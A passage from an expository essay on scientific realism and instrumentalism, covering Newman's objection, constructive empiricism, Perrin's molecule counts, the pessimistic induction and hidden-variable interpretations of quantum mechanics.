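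### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman had explained why in 1928, in a review of a book by Bertrand Russell, who held that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman argued that if there are enough things, they will always have whatever structure we like.

In standard logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, whether or not the members of each pair have anything to do with each other. If *a*, *b* and *c* are three points in empty space on the other side of the galaxy, then the set of pairs (flash 1, *a*), (flash 2, *b*) and (flash 3, *c*) is a relation that pairs each of the lamp's flashes with a different unobservable thing. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true even if there are no particles and nothing caused the flashes. It requires only the three flashes and at least three unobservable things.

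A Ramsey sentence that describes a larger structure is no harder to satisfy. Suppose a physicist believes that moments of time are ordered like the real numbers. The Ramsey sentence is that some relation orders some things like the real numbers. If a line in space has as many points as there are real numbers, its points make the sentence true, whatever time is like.

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman applied the objection to Ramsey sentences in general in 1985, and Ketland proved a corrected version of their claim. A theory's Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model that matches everything observable and contains the same number of unobservable things as the real world. Such a model is enough because we can pair each unobservable thing in it with a different one in the world, leaving none out. We can then define relations that hold among real things exactly when the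 model's relations hold among their partners. The real things, with these relations, satisfy the theory, so its Ramsey sentence is true.

Someone who believes the Ramsey sentence of a theory of electrons believes that the theory fits everything observable and that a certain number of unobservable things exist, which is hardly more than an instrumentalist believes.

Zahar (2004) replies that the charge of triviality ignores the central role of observation. He is right that a Ramsey sentence is not trivial, since it can turn out false if the theory's predictions fail. But Ketland complains in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) that replies of this kind misunderstand the objection, which concerns what a Ramsey sentence adds to the theory's predictions. It still adds only a claim about how many objects there are.

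A better reply is to limit which relations count. We could keep the word "caused", so the claim about the lamp becomes "a different unobservable thing caused each flash". Points on the other side of the galaxy would no longer make it true. This seems to me the natural belief about the lamp, but it is no longer a claim about structure alone, because it specifies what kind of relation the hidden things stand in.

 

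Lutz draws a related distinction in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*. Knowing only that some relation with a certain structure exists amounts to knowing how many things there are, while knowing the structure of the relations that actually hold is far from trivial. For time, this is the difference between "some relation orders some things like the real numbers" and "*earlier than* orders moments like the real numbers". We can make the second claim only if we can already refer to *earlier than*, and a Ramsey sentence removes the term that does so. *Ramsey equivalence* (2016) argues that modifying the Ramsey sentence doesn't solve the problem, because treating anything like it as a theory's structural content leads to implausible conclusions about which theories are equivalent.

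Structural realism can survive Newman's objection only by claiming knowledge beyond the content of the Ramsey sentence. A structural realist who believes that hidden things cause flashes has to defend that belief against the same doubts that any other realist faces.

### Accepting a theory without believing it

Van Fraassen thought that Craig's theorem and Ramsey sentences solved problems that philosophers had created for themselves by treating theories as sets of sentences. As a constructive empiricist, he leaves a theory's wording unchanged and takes it literally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that science aims at *empirically adequate* theories, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate.

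A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. More precisely, it must have at least one model into which all the observable phenomena fit, including things that nobody ever observes, such as the relay in a box that stays sealed. A theory that predicts every movement of the needle but is wrong about the relay is therefore not empirically adequate. So constructive empiricism gives no reason to be agnostic about hidden mechanisms that are large enough to see.

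Accepting a theory also involves a commitment to work with it. A physicist who accepts the theory of electrons uses it to design experiments and explain results, and talks about electrons as everyone else does. Most people would say that Robert Millikan discovered a fact about electrons when he measured their charge. Van Fraassen says that Millikan found a regularity in observable things and used it to fill in a number that the theory had left blank. He also thinks that a theory can explain something without being believed, since Newton's theory explains the tides and Niels Bohr's early model of the atom explained the spectrum of hydrogen, although physicists no longer think either is true.

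This avoids the main problems with Craig's version, because the scientist keeps the original theory. It is less clear that scientists believe their theories are empirically adequate, since they often work with theories they know get some observations wrong. Van Fraassen can answer that acceptance comes in degrees.

### Why empirical adequacy is more probable than truth

If a theory is true, it is also empirically adequate, but it could be empirically adequate without being true. So:

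P(adequate) = P(true) + P(adequate but false)

The last term cannot be negative, so empirical adequacy is never less probable than truth. Suppose a theory of electrons has a probability of 0.90 of being true and 0.04 of being false but empirically adequate, so that its probability of being empirically adequate is 0.94. Further successful predictions can raise that probability close to 1, but as with the switch and the radio link, the probability of truth cannot rise above 0.90/0.94, or about 0.96.

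This does not show that we should believe only that a theory is empirically adequate. Van Dyck, in *Constructive Empiricism and the Argument from Underdetermination*, points out that every informative belief involves a risk of error. Someone who cared only about avoiding error would believe nothing but tautologies, such as "either it is raining or it isn't". Believing that a theory is empirically adequate is already a large risk, and a realist takes a slightly larger one to learn more. Van Fraassen replies that taking one risk doesn't oblige anyone to take another. That is true, but it doesn't make the second risk unreasonable.

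Many philosophers have assumed that van Fraassen needs the underdetermination argument here. Psillos wrote in 1999 that van Fraassen uses it centrally, and Kukla tried to reconstruct it from van Fraassen's writings, though he found it "curiously difficult to locate the exact place" where it is stated. Van Dyck argues that van Fraassen doesn't make the argument, and that his examples of equivalent theories, including the drifting Newtonian universe, serve only to show that empirical adequacy differs from truth, so that someone can consistently believe a theory is empirically adequate without believing it is true.

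The argument would conflict with his view that any coherent set of beliefs is rational. He denies only that the evidence can oblige us to believe in electrons. Gideon Rosen adds that the argument would also count against constructive empiricism. Our current evidence fits "this theory is right about all observable phenomena" and "this theory is right about everything observed so far" equally well, so if equal fit ruled out belief, nobody could believe that a theory was empirically adequate.

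Refuting the equal-support premise therefore does not refute van Fraassen. But his position is weaker than it looks, because it concerns the aim of science and not what individuals should believe. He allows that scientists may believe the theories they accept are true, and he regards surveys of their beliefs as irrelevant to his view. If agnosticism and belief are both rational, a realist has no reason to stop believing in electrons. The remaining disagreement is about whether the extra beliefs about unobservables are worth having.

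### Where the observable ends

Van Fraassen counts Jupiter's moons as observable because an astronaut could go and look at them. Grover Maxwell had already argued in 1962 that there is no natural place to draw a line between the observable and the unobservable. We can look through a window, then through spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a powerful one, and each step is small.

Van Fraassen accepts that the boundary between observable and unobservable is vague, but thinks there are clear cases on both sides. As Hacking explains in *Microscopes*, van Fraassen sees a difference in kind between binoculars and microscopes. We can walk up to a tree we have seen through binoculars, but we can never see a blood platelet with the naked eye.

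Hacking's best-known objection involves a machine that makes metal grids of the same shape in smaller and smaller sizes. The smallest are invisible to the naked eye, but microscopes that work on different physical principles all show them with the same shape as the grids we can see. Hacking thought it absurd to call this a gigantic coincidence. Van Fraassen replied that Hacking assumes what is in dispute when he says that we *made* the tiny grid in that shape, and that similarities between images need not have a true explanation.

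Van Fraassen also compared microscope images with rainbows. Many people can see and photograph a rainbow, but there is no coloured arch in the sky, and photographs taken from different places would put it in different places. When a tree is reflected in a lake, we can look at both the tree and its reflection and check how they are related. We can't compare a paramecium with its microscope image in this way, so he thinks we may remain agnostic about whether the image is of a real thing.

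The rainbow comparison doesn't answer Hacking's point about agreement. We stop believing that a rainbow is a physical arch because observations from different positions don't fit a single object, whereas the observations of the grid do. It would be very surprising for a dozen unrelated processes to produce the same grid if microscopes did not reveal the shapes of tiny things. Van Fraassen is entitled to leave the agreement unexplained, but a realist who explains it reasons much like someone who trusts several independent witnesses because their accounts match.

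Paul Churchland imagined creatures like us but with an electron microscope for a left eye. Viruses would be observable to them, though they would receive the same information as a human looking into an ordinary electron microscope. Van Fraassen answered that viruses would become observable if we counted these creatures as part of our community, and that otherwise we should treat the creatures as reliable instruments. In *Constructive Empiricism* (2023), Norton makes a point similar to Churchland's about migratory birds, some of which can sense the Earth's magnetic field. If humans had this sense, van Fraassen would let us believe in the field, yet we can already map it with compasses, perhaps better than the birds can.

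Martin Kusch defends the line between observables and unobservables by arguing that trusting our eyes requires only a theory of eyesight, while trusting a microscope also requires a theory of the microscope. Extra assumptions add risk, but how much depends on the instrument. For example, a good microscope in a well-lit laboratory is more reliable than the naked eye at dusk.

### Whether unobserved observables are a safer bet

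Empirical adequacy covers far more than anyone will ever check, including the shape of every boulder on planets nobody will visit. Someone who remains agnostic about electrons after more than a century of experiments may therefore have to believe a theory's claims about those boulders on much thinner evidence.

A stricter empiricist could believe only what a theory implies about things people have already observed. Bradley Monton and van Fraassen reply that scientists would then have no scientific reason to do experiments that produce new phenomena, which good scientists plainly do. Hricko, in *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science*, prefers an intermediate standard, on which a theory must be right about everything people actually observe, past, present or future. Hricko avoids the objection about new experiments by denying that science has a single primary aim, so that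 aims other than getting the observed phenomena right can give scientists reasons to do them.

None of these standards makes prediction safe, since even Hricko's includes observations that nobody has made yet. Van Fraassen does not claim to have a rule that justifies such predictions, and in 2007 he wrote, "I do not think that there is such a thing as Induction". Norton concludes that constructive empiricism rests on complete scepticism about learning from experience, and that van Fraassen recognised this only later. If Norton is right, the view offers no evidence-based reason to trust a prediction about the needle's next movement more than the claim that there are electrons in the wire. It shows only that believing both is riskier than believing the prediction alone.

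### More recent instrumentalists

Darrell Rowbottom, who defends a view he calls cognitive instrumentalism, doubts that science has a central aim at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of aliens who accept theories without believing them to be either true or empirically adequate, and who might believe only that the theories solve many problems. The aliens have universities, use methods similar to ours and build spacecraft, and Rowbottom thinks it would be strange to deny that they do science. A constructive empiricist can answer that their theories would have to be at least roughly right about observable things for the spacecraft to work. That seems correct, but the aliens could need accurate predictions to succeed without accurate prediction being the aim of their science.

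Stanford also calls himself an instrumentalist, but he is willing to believe some claims about unobservables. He judges each theory by how well scientists have explored the alternatives, and withholds belief from theories in fields where scientists have a record of failing to think of serious ones. On this approach, believing in blood platelets could be safer than believing in an event in the remote past that someone could have watched.

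## Atoms, and the arguments from the successes and failures of past science

Around 1900, physicists had two accounts of heat and gases. Thermodynamics related measurable quantities, such as pressure and temperature, without any claim about what matter consists of. The kinetic theory explained many of the same relations by supposing that matter consists of molecules in constant motion. On this theory, heat is that motion, and a gas exerts pressure because its molecules strike the walls of its container. The two accounts agreed about nearly everything anyone had measured. The physicist Ernst Mach and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald declined to believe in atoms, and Ostwald's textbooks treated them as a convenient way to picture chemical facts.

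The kinetic theory also had serious difficulty explaining how much heat gases absorb. A gas needs more heat to warm by one degree when it is free to expand than when a rigid container holds it. According to the theory, the ratio of the two amounts is (*n* + 2)/*n*, where *n* is the number of independent ways a molecule can move. For smooth, hard spheres that only travel in three dimensions, the ratio is 5/3, or about 1.67, but experiments gave about 1.4. For molecules that also rotate about three axes, it is 1.33, and vibrations make it smaller still. James Clerk Maxwell concluded in 1860 that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis".

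Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, argues from such episodes that the doubts about atoms were scientific and did not come from a philosophical refusal to posit unobservables. Supporters of energetics, the rival programme that Ostwald favoured, posited new kinds of energy that were as unobservable as atoms.

### Counting molecules

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown reported that microscopic grains in water never stop jiggling. In *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire* (1909), the physicist Jean Perrin describes how Louis-Georges Gouy later ruled out the obvious explanations. The motion continued at night in a country cellar, so passing traffic was not causing it. Neighbouring grains moved independently, so currents were not carrying them along. Reducing the light to a thousandth of its intensity also had no effect.

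Gouy saw that this motion conflicts with a strict reading of the second law of thermodynamics. A grain denser than water sometimes rises, and the energy that lifts it must come from the heat of the surrounding water. The strict law forbids this when everything is at the same temperature. The kinetic theory allows it, but makes it very improbable for large objects, such as the building stones in Perrin's example. The two theories had therefore never been empirically equivalent. Nobody could test them by waiting for a kettle to freeze on a fire, but the same kind of exception could be seen in small grains under a microscope.

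In 1905 Albert Einstein worked out how far the grains should wander if molecules were striking them from all sides. The impacts push a grain in random directions, while the water's viscosity (its resistance to flow) slows it down. If *x* is the distance a grain has moved along one line after time *t*, the average of *x*² is:

⟨*x*²⟩ = *RTt* / (3π*ηaN*)

Here *R* is the constant in the gas law, *T* is the absolute temperature, *η* is the viscosity and *a* is the grain's radius. *N* is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. All the other quantities can be measured, so anyone who tracks enough grains can calculate *N*.

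With today's value of *N*, about 6.02 × 10²³, a grain one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across in water at 20 °C will typically have moved about 5 micrometres along a given line after 30 seconds. If *N* were 100 times smaller, each molecule would be 100 times heavier, and the grain would move ten times as far.

Before Perrin tested this formula, he had already estimated *N* without following any grain. Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls the molecules down while their motion scatters them. Perrin reasoned that grains in water should thin out too, but over a much shorter distance because they are heavier. In one mixture of water and gamboge, a dried resin, the number of grains roughly halved with every 30 micrometres of height. Oxygen at room temperature takes about 5.4 kilometres to thin out by half, which is 180 million times as far. A grain therefore weighs 180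 million times as much as an oxygen molecule, after allowing for buoyancy. With the same allowance, each grain had a mass of about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams, so an oxygen molecule has a mass of about 4.6 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of oxygen contain about 7 × 10²³ molecules.

Perrin then compared his results with estimates from quite different phenomena. The table gives a selection.

| Phenomenon | Estimate of *N* (× 10²³) |
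|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6 |
| Thinning out of grains with height | 7.05 |
| Distance that grains wander | 7.15 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Diffusion of dissolved substances | 4 to 9 |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 3 to 15 |
| Charge on fine dust in a gas | 6.4 |
| Charge of the alpha particles from radium | 6.2 |
| Helium produced by radium | 7.1 |
| Infrared radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 |

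Perrin insisted that the estimates could not have influenced each other, even unconsciously. He gave the example of the calculation from helium, which came after he had published his own results. This timing rules out an influence on Perrin, but not on the person who did the later calculation.

In 1909 Ostwald announced in a new edition of his textbook that he now accepted atoms. *Perrin's Experiment Handed Ostwald 'Avogadro's Constant'* (2020) attributes the change to Perrin's results, although Ostwald also cited J. J. Thomson's work on counting charged particles in gases. Henri Poincaré, another doubter, soon accepted them too. Mach never announced a change of mind in print.

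### What the agreement of the estimates shows

In 1984 the philosopher Wesley Salmon interpreted the case as an inference to a common cause. When two students hand in identical essays, we suspect that they copied from the same source. Salmon argued that, similarly, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for such different experiments to give the same number if there were no molecules.

We can roughly estimate how unlikely the agreement would be if there were no molecules. Suppose each method could then have given any value from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶, with every power of ten equally likely. The chance that a second estimate would fall within a factor of 1.25 of the first is about 3%, and the chance that four more would all do so is about one in a million. These figures assume that the results would be scattered at random without molecules. The agreement would not count against a hypothesis in which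 there are no molecules but the methods still agree. However, none of the sceptics had proposed a theory that predicted the agreement.

"Common cause" is a slightly misleading name, since the molecules in Perrin's dish have no effect on radium. The common explanation for the experiments is that all matter consists of molecules.

Perrin noticed that the agreement could be described without molecules. In *Atoms* (1913; English translation 1916), he listed 13 equations for *N* and pointed out that eliminating *N* leaves 12 equations between observable quantities. For example, we could predict how fast tiny spheres will spread through water from the intensity of the yellow light at the mouth of a furnace. An instrumentalist could believe these 12 equations and nothing more. Perrin replied that nobody would have found them without the idea of molecules, and that removing it would be like cutting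 the roots of a growing plant. By itself, this is only a reason to keep using the idea. It becomes a reason to believe it if we add, as Salmon did, that a false idea would be very unlikely to produce so many correct and unexpected connections.

Van Fraassen reads Perrin as taking the existence of molecules for granted and measuring quantities that the kinetic theory had left undetermined, rather than looking for evidence of molecules. Chemists could work out that a water molecule has 18 times the mass of a hydrogen atom, for instance, but not what either mass was. Van Fraassen borrows two requirements from the mathematician Hermann Weyl. Scientists must be able to determine each significant quantity in a theory from measurements, usually with help from the theory itself, and different ways of doing so must give the same value.

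An example that van Fraassen adapts from Clark Glymour shows that relying on the theory need not make the result circular. Suppose a gas obeys the law *PV* = *RT*, but we don't know the constant *R*. A first reading of pressure 2, volume 3 and temperature 30 gives *R* = 0.2. A second reading of pressure 3, volume 1 and temperature 15 also gives 0.2. If the second temperature had been 11, that reading would have given about 0.27, and no value of *R* would have fitted both readings.

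The atomic theory had failed a test like this before. The chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas estimated atomic weights from the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour, and his results conflicted with other estimates. By 1836 he wanted to erase the word "atom" from science. The error turned out to be in an auxiliary assumption about how many atoms each molecule of vapour contains.

Van Fraassen concludes that Perrin put an end to the idea that physics might do better with a rival to atomic theory. Van Fraassen is right that Perrin could not have shown the kinetic theory to be true as it stood, because it represented molecules as hard, elastic spheres, and physicists already had evidence against that. But he does not explain why the measurements agreed. They could have disagreed, as Dumas's did, and the existence of molecules would explain why they didn't.

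Chen and Hricko take a middle position in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*. They argue that if we can determine how many particles there are in a given amount of a substance, we have good reason to believe in the particles. On this view, Perrin's work justified a minimal belief in atoms and molecules as separate, unobservable particles, but it did not confirm the kinetic theory, which he used as a tool. But the belief must also include some assumptions about how molecules affect grains, because the count depends on them. Mayo (1986) makes this point against the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, arguing that we can infer such causes only if we also infer some laws about how they produce what we observe.

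The usual view, which Haw (2002) repeats, is that this research established that molecules are real. Smith and Seth (2020), in *Brownian motion and molecular reality*, re-examined the experiments and found that they gave Perrin very little access to the molecular realm. He measured the average kinetic energy of his grains, but to calculate *N* he assumed that the molecules of the surrounding liquid had the same average energy. Smith and Seth report that this assumption became harder to defend between 1908 and 1913, when work on alpha particles, ionisation and the radiation from hot bodies gave significantly lower values of *N*.

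The modern value supports them to some extent. Perrin's preferred figure of 7.05 × 10²³ was 17% too high. The 13 estimates in *Atoms* range from 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³, and 11 of them are above the modern value, so some of the methods may have shared an error. An error of this size hardly affects the realist's argument that molecules exist, which needs only rough agreement, but it does matter for the claim that the estimates were fully independent.

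In their chapter *Implications for Molecular-Kinetic Theory*, Smith and Seth conclude that Perrin had conclusive evidence that random, highly localised fluctuations occur in the liquid. These could not occur if the liquid were continuous. Inferring molecules from these fluctuations takes further evidence, but by 1913 physicists had a good deal of it. As *Atoms* describes, Ernest Rutherford could count alpha particles, which are charged helium atoms, by the flashes they made on a screen, and C. T. R. Wilson had photographed their paths as lines of water droplets. It was reasonable to believe in atoms by then, though Perrin's grains alone may not have been enough evidence.

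### The no-miracles argument

Perrin's reasoning is often classed as inference to the best explanation, and the no-miracles argument applies the same method to science as a whole. Many scientific theories accurately predict phenomena that nobody had in mind when devising the theories. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make this success a miracle. We should expect such success if the theories are at least approximately true.

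Van Fraassen argued instead that current theories are successful because scientists discard the ones that fail, just as the animals alive today are good at surviving because those that weren't died out. This explains why current theories fit the results that scientists used to select them. It doesn't explain why they also predict new kinds of result, unless theories that passed earlier tests tend to share something that helps them pass new ones.

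P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender raised a more damaging objection in 2004. They argued that the no-miracles argument depends on the base rate of true theories among those available, and that nobody knows this rate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 theories are true, and that 95% of true theories succeed but only 5% of false ones do. Then 95 true theories and 495 false ones will succeed, so a successful theory has only a 16% chance of being true, even though success is a good test. If half of the 10,000 were true, the chance would be 95%.

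Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann replied in 2018 that the overall rate of success in a field is evidence about the base rate. With the same figures, half the theories in a field could succeed only if half of them were true. This is correct, but it assumes we know how often a false theory succeeds, and critics of realism think false theories succeed quite often.

The objection has less force against the argument for atoms. In 1909 nobody had to treat the atomic theory as a random draw from all the theories anyone had proposed, because chemists already knew that elements combine in simple proportions, which atoms would explain. Peter Achinstein's reconstruction of Perrin's argument therefore starts with a probability of at least one half for the atomic hypothesis, and Perrin's results raise it. Psillos objects that arguments about particular cases still use inference to the best explanation,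 which needs a general defence. Chen and Hricko deny this, because their criterion depends on what an experiment can count. But defending that criterion to someone who doubts that counting unobservable things is ever reliable seems to require some more general reasoning.

### Using unobservable things as tools

Ian Hacking thought philosophers had paid too much attention to whether theories are true. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he described how physicists at Stanford University looked for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge. They adjusted the charge on a supercooled metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons, which have the opposite charge. "If you can spray them, then they are real," he wrote. On this view, known as entity realism, the best reason to believe in electrons is that people can use them to produce effects in something else. The physicists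 don't have to believe any particular theory of what electrons are.

Hacking's argument fits ordinary scientific judgement well. In 1989 Don Eigler at IBM used a fine metal tip to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. It would be odd to accept this result while staying agnostic about whether xenon atoms exist. Entity realism also explains how belief in electrons could survive several changes in the theory about them.

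One problem is that scientists can seem to manipulate things that don't exist. Axel Gelfert's examples come from solid-state physics, where researchers speak of controlling "quasi-particles" that are really patterns in the behaviour of many electrons. We need some theory of what is going on to tell a successful manipulation from an apparent one. Manipulation is also too narrow to be the only criterion, because we can't manipulate distant stars, and Perrin could count molecules without being able to move a single one.

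Manipulation also fails to rule out rivals that predict the same results for every intervention. On Kukla's simplest rival, there are no electrons, but the metal ball changes its charge as if there were. Intervention still has a real advantage over passive observation, because it can rule out many of the rivals that scientists would take seriously, such as the hypothesis that two things vary together only because something else affects both.

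### Successful theories that turned out to be false

In 1981 Larry Laudan listed a dozen theories that were successful in their day but that scientists later rejected. They include the phlogiston theory of burning, the theory that light is a wave in an ether, and the caloric theory, on which heat is a fluid. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the caloric theory to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was about 15% too low, and Sadi Carnot used it in 1824 to derive a limit on engine efficiency that physicists still accept. The miasma theory of cholera, with its formula for deaths at different elevations, would also fit on the list.

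Such cases are the basis of the *pessimistic induction*, the argument that since many successful theories of the past were false, today's successful theories are probably false too. They also threaten the no-miracles argument directly, because if false theories often succeed, truth isn't needed to explain success.

However, a long list of failures isn't enough, as the base-rate example shows. Of the 590 successful theories in the example, 495 were false, although a true theory was 19 times as likely to succeed as a false one. If scientists have since discarded most of the false theories, a much larger share of today's successes may be true. To estimate how often false theories succeed, we would also need to count the false theories that failed, most of which are forgotten.

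Realists also reply that much of the old theories survives. Physicists kept Fresnel's equations after giving up his ether, which is the main attraction of structural realism. Psillos argues more generally that we should believe the parts of a theory that its successes depended on, and that the discarded parts usually contributed nothing to those successes. Carnot's work is a hard case for this reply. He compared heat flowing through an engine to water falling over a mill wheel, and assumed that no heat is used up in the process. His derivation relied on this assumption, which is false because some of the heat turns into work. Physicists later found a derivation that doesn't need it, but no one in 1824 could have known which parts of Carnot's argument to believe.

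The history of atoms gives some support to both realists and instrumentalists. Perrin conceded at the end of *Atoms* that the original theory had lost its definiteness as it triumphed, because atoms were no longer eternal or indivisible. Quantum mechanics has since changed the picture much further, but Avogadro's number has survived these changes. NIST, the American standards institute, describes a more recent project in which eight institutes worked together to count the atoms in a 94-millimetre sphere. Smith and Seth's *Postscript on the Realism-Instrumentalism Debate* takes no side on realism, but argues that the equations used in such measurements, and the values they yield, have the best claim of anything in science to be permanent.

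### Alternatives that nobody had thought of

Kyle Stanford dismisses all-purpose methods for generating rival theories, but he thinks history gives us a better reason to expect real rivals. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he claims that scientists in virtually every field have repeatedly been able to think of only one or a few theories that the available evidence supported well. Later scientists routinely, though not always, thought of radically different theories that the earlier evidence supported just as well. Stanford infers that many of today's fundamental theories probably have serious alternatives that nobody has yet conceived.

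One of his examples is heredity. Charles Darwin thought that every part of a parent's body sends tiny particles to the reproductive organs, and that these build the matching parts of the child. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton later suggested that parent and child resemble each other because both develop from the same line of hereditary material, which the parent's body merely passes on. The evidence available to Darwin fitted this idea equally well, but he had not considered it, and he had trouble understanding it when Galton explained it.

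This argument differs from Laudan's because it concerns the abilities of scientists more than the fate of theories. It also doesn't require empirically equivalent rivals, since an unconceived theory may make different predictions that scientists could easily test if they thought of the theory. But inference to the best explanation can only choose from the explanations somebody has proposed, and the true one may not be among them.

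Ludwig Fahrbach replied in 2011 that science today is too different from the science of the past for the comparison to work. He estimated that at least 95% of all scientific work had been done since 1915, and hardly any of the best-supported theories of that period had been overturned. Most of the theories on Laudan's list date from before then. The growth of science is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the amount of research doubles every 20 years, about 97% of it always belongs to the last hundred years. Scientists could have made the same argument in 1900, when most physicists believed in the ether. The survival of so many well-tested theories is stronger evidence, although a century may be too short to tell. Stanford adds that large, professional science may have become more conservative, because grants and peer review favour work that extends accepted theories.

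Stanford and Sherrilyn Roush also disagreed about atoms. Roush argued in 2005 that Perrin had overcome the problem by testing a modest hypothesis against everything incompatible with it, including theories nobody had thought of. Stanford denied that scientists can usually divide up the possibilities so neatly. In 2015 he accepted that "atoms exist" is probably true, but argued that this should not comfort realists, because future scientists might keep the word "atom" while changing their conception of atoms as profoundly as scientists have in the past. This moves the dispute from whether atoms exist to how much of what we now believe about them will last, and more minimal beliefs are safer in that respect.

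Norton's draft chapter *Small-r realism* (2026) proposes to stop looking for a general answer. Small-r realism is the view that experience can strongly support claims about the world, including deep theoretical ones, but can never make them certain. Whether experience strongly supports a particular claim is a question for the relevant science. For example, Norton thinks that the evidence for the expansion of the universe is very strong, and that every theory of quantum gravity is still speculative.

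Norton compares the failures of past science to the failure of an inference that a 20-year-old American could make every morning. On average, such a person has 20,319 days left to live. If they conclude each day that it will not be their last, they will be right 20,318 times and wrong once. The single failure doesn't make the other inferences unreasonable. Norton mainly objects that the pessimistic induction discounts the evidence for every present theory without examining any of it.

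The comparison works for claims as well supported as the claim that a healthy young person will live until tomorrow. Stanford's argument raises doubts about whether we can identify those claims. If a theory's support seems strong only because nobody has thought of a serious competitor, examining the evidence more closely may not reveal the weakness. Norton can answer that strong evidence often does more than favor a theory over its known competitors, as when many separate methods agree on the number of molecules in a gram of oxygen. That agreement makes atoms a better case for realism than Darwin's hereditary particles, which nobody had measured by any method.

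Even a very well-supported claim may leave the hidden structure unclear. Norton notes that the entropy of a kilogram of water increases by about 6.05 kilojoules per kelvin when it boils at 100 °C. Physicists have been sure of such figures since the nineteenth century, but they still disagree about whether entropy is a physical quantity like energy, a measure of randomness or a measure of information.

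## Hidden variables in quantum mechanics

Physicists now agree that atoms exist, but they disagree about what quantum mechanics, their best theory of atoms, describes. The theory represents an electron by a wave function, ψ, which assigns a complex number to each point in space. Schrödinger's equation determines how ψ changes over time. The Born rule turns ψ into predictions by making the probability of finding the electron near a point proportional to |ψ|², the squared magnitude of ψ there.

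Suppose someone fires electrons one at a time at a barrier with two narrow slits. Each electron's wave function passes through both slits and spreads across the screen behind them, yet the electron makes a single spot. After thousands of electrons, the spots form the bands that |ψ|² predicts. Textbooks explain the single spots by adding a rule that measurement makes the wave function collapse at random onto one result. The rule doesn't specify exactly what counts as a measurement, and physicists call this the measurement problem.

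Hidden-variable theories hold that ψ is incomplete and that further facts about each electron determine where its spot will appear. In 1932 John von Neumann claimed to have proved that no such theory could agree with quantum mechanics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics*, nearly all physicists and philosophers of science believed him. David Bohm published a counterexample in 1952, and the physicist John Bell later wrote that he had seen "the impossible done".

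### Bohm's theory

In Bohm's theory, which Louis de Broglie had first proposed in 1927, an electron is a particle that always has a definite position. The wave function is also real, and it moves the particle according to the guidance equation:

velocity = (ħ/*m*) Im(∇ψ/ψ)

Here *m* is the particle's mass, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, ∇ψ is the rate at which ψ changes from place to place, and Im means the imaginary part. We can picture the complex number at each point as a clock hand with a length and an angle. The velocity depends only on how fast the hand turns as we move through space. In the two-slit experiment, the wave goes through both slits but each electron goes through only one. The electron's starting position determines which slit it goes through and where it lands.

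The theory makes the standard predictions if the starting positions follow the Born rule. For a large number of electrons with the same wave function ψ, this means that the density ρ of their starting positions equals |ψ|².

1. Electrons don't appear or vanish, so ρ changes only because they move. This gives ∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρ*v*), where *v* is their velocity. The right-hand side is the net flow into each small region.
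2. Schrödinger's equation implies a similar law for |ψ|². It is ∂|ψ|²/∂t = −∇·*j*, where *j* = (ħ/*m*) Im(ψ\*∇ψ) and ψ\* is the complex conjugate of ψ.
3. Bohm's velocity is equal to *j*/|ψ|², so we can replace *j* with |ψ|²*v*. Now |ψ|² obeys the same equation as ρ.
4. If ρ equals |ψ|² at the start, it therefore equals |ψ|² at every later time.

Agreement about positions is enough to make the predictions coincide, because every experiment's result is recorded as the position of something, such as a spot on a screen or a pointer on a dial. The same reasoning applies to the particles in the pointer. It also implies that nobody can learn an electron's position precisely enough to predict the next spot more accurately than the Born rule allows.

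Even if electrons follow paths, we can't infer those paths from the statistics. Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis (2025), in *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics*, point out that we can add to the probability current *j* any flow that doesn't build up or drain away anywhere. This changes the electrons' paths but leaves their density the same at all times, just as stirring a full bath changes the path of each drop of water but leaves the bath equally full everywhere. Infinitely many laws of motion therefore give different paths but the same density.

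Bohm's theory uses the particles' positions to explain why each measurement has a single result. Anyone who discards their paths as superfluous, like the ether's state of rest, therefore needs another explanation.

### Many worlds and spontaneous collapse

Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that Schrödinger's equation applies to everything, including detectors and physicists, and that the wave function never collapses. Under this many-worlds interpretation, when a physicist measures an electron that could go left or right, the wave function splits into two branches. One version of the physicist sees the electron on the left, and another sees it on the right. The interpretation needs no hidden variables, but it has trouble explaining probability. If the Born rule gives "left" a 90% chance and both results are certain to happen, it isn't obvious what the 90% refers to.

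Bohm's wave function never collapses either, so it has the same branches, but in Bohm's theory only one branch contains the particles. The others are empty waves.

Collapse theories change Schrödinger's equation instead. In the GRW version, which GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published in 1986, each particle's wave function shrinks suddenly, at random times, to a region about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide. For a single particle this happens about once in 300 million years on average. A pointer with 10²³ particles undergoes about ten million such collapses every second, and any one of them puts the whole pointer in one place.

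GRW isn't empirically equivalent to standard quantum mechanics, because it predicts that large enough objects will fail to show interference bands and that the random collapses will warm matter very slightly. No experiment has yet found evidence of a change to Schrödinger's equation (Gibney, 2025, *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*). Supporters can respond to each null result by making the collapses rarer or weaker, but only up to a point, because a theory with too little collapse would no longer explain why pointers have definite positions.

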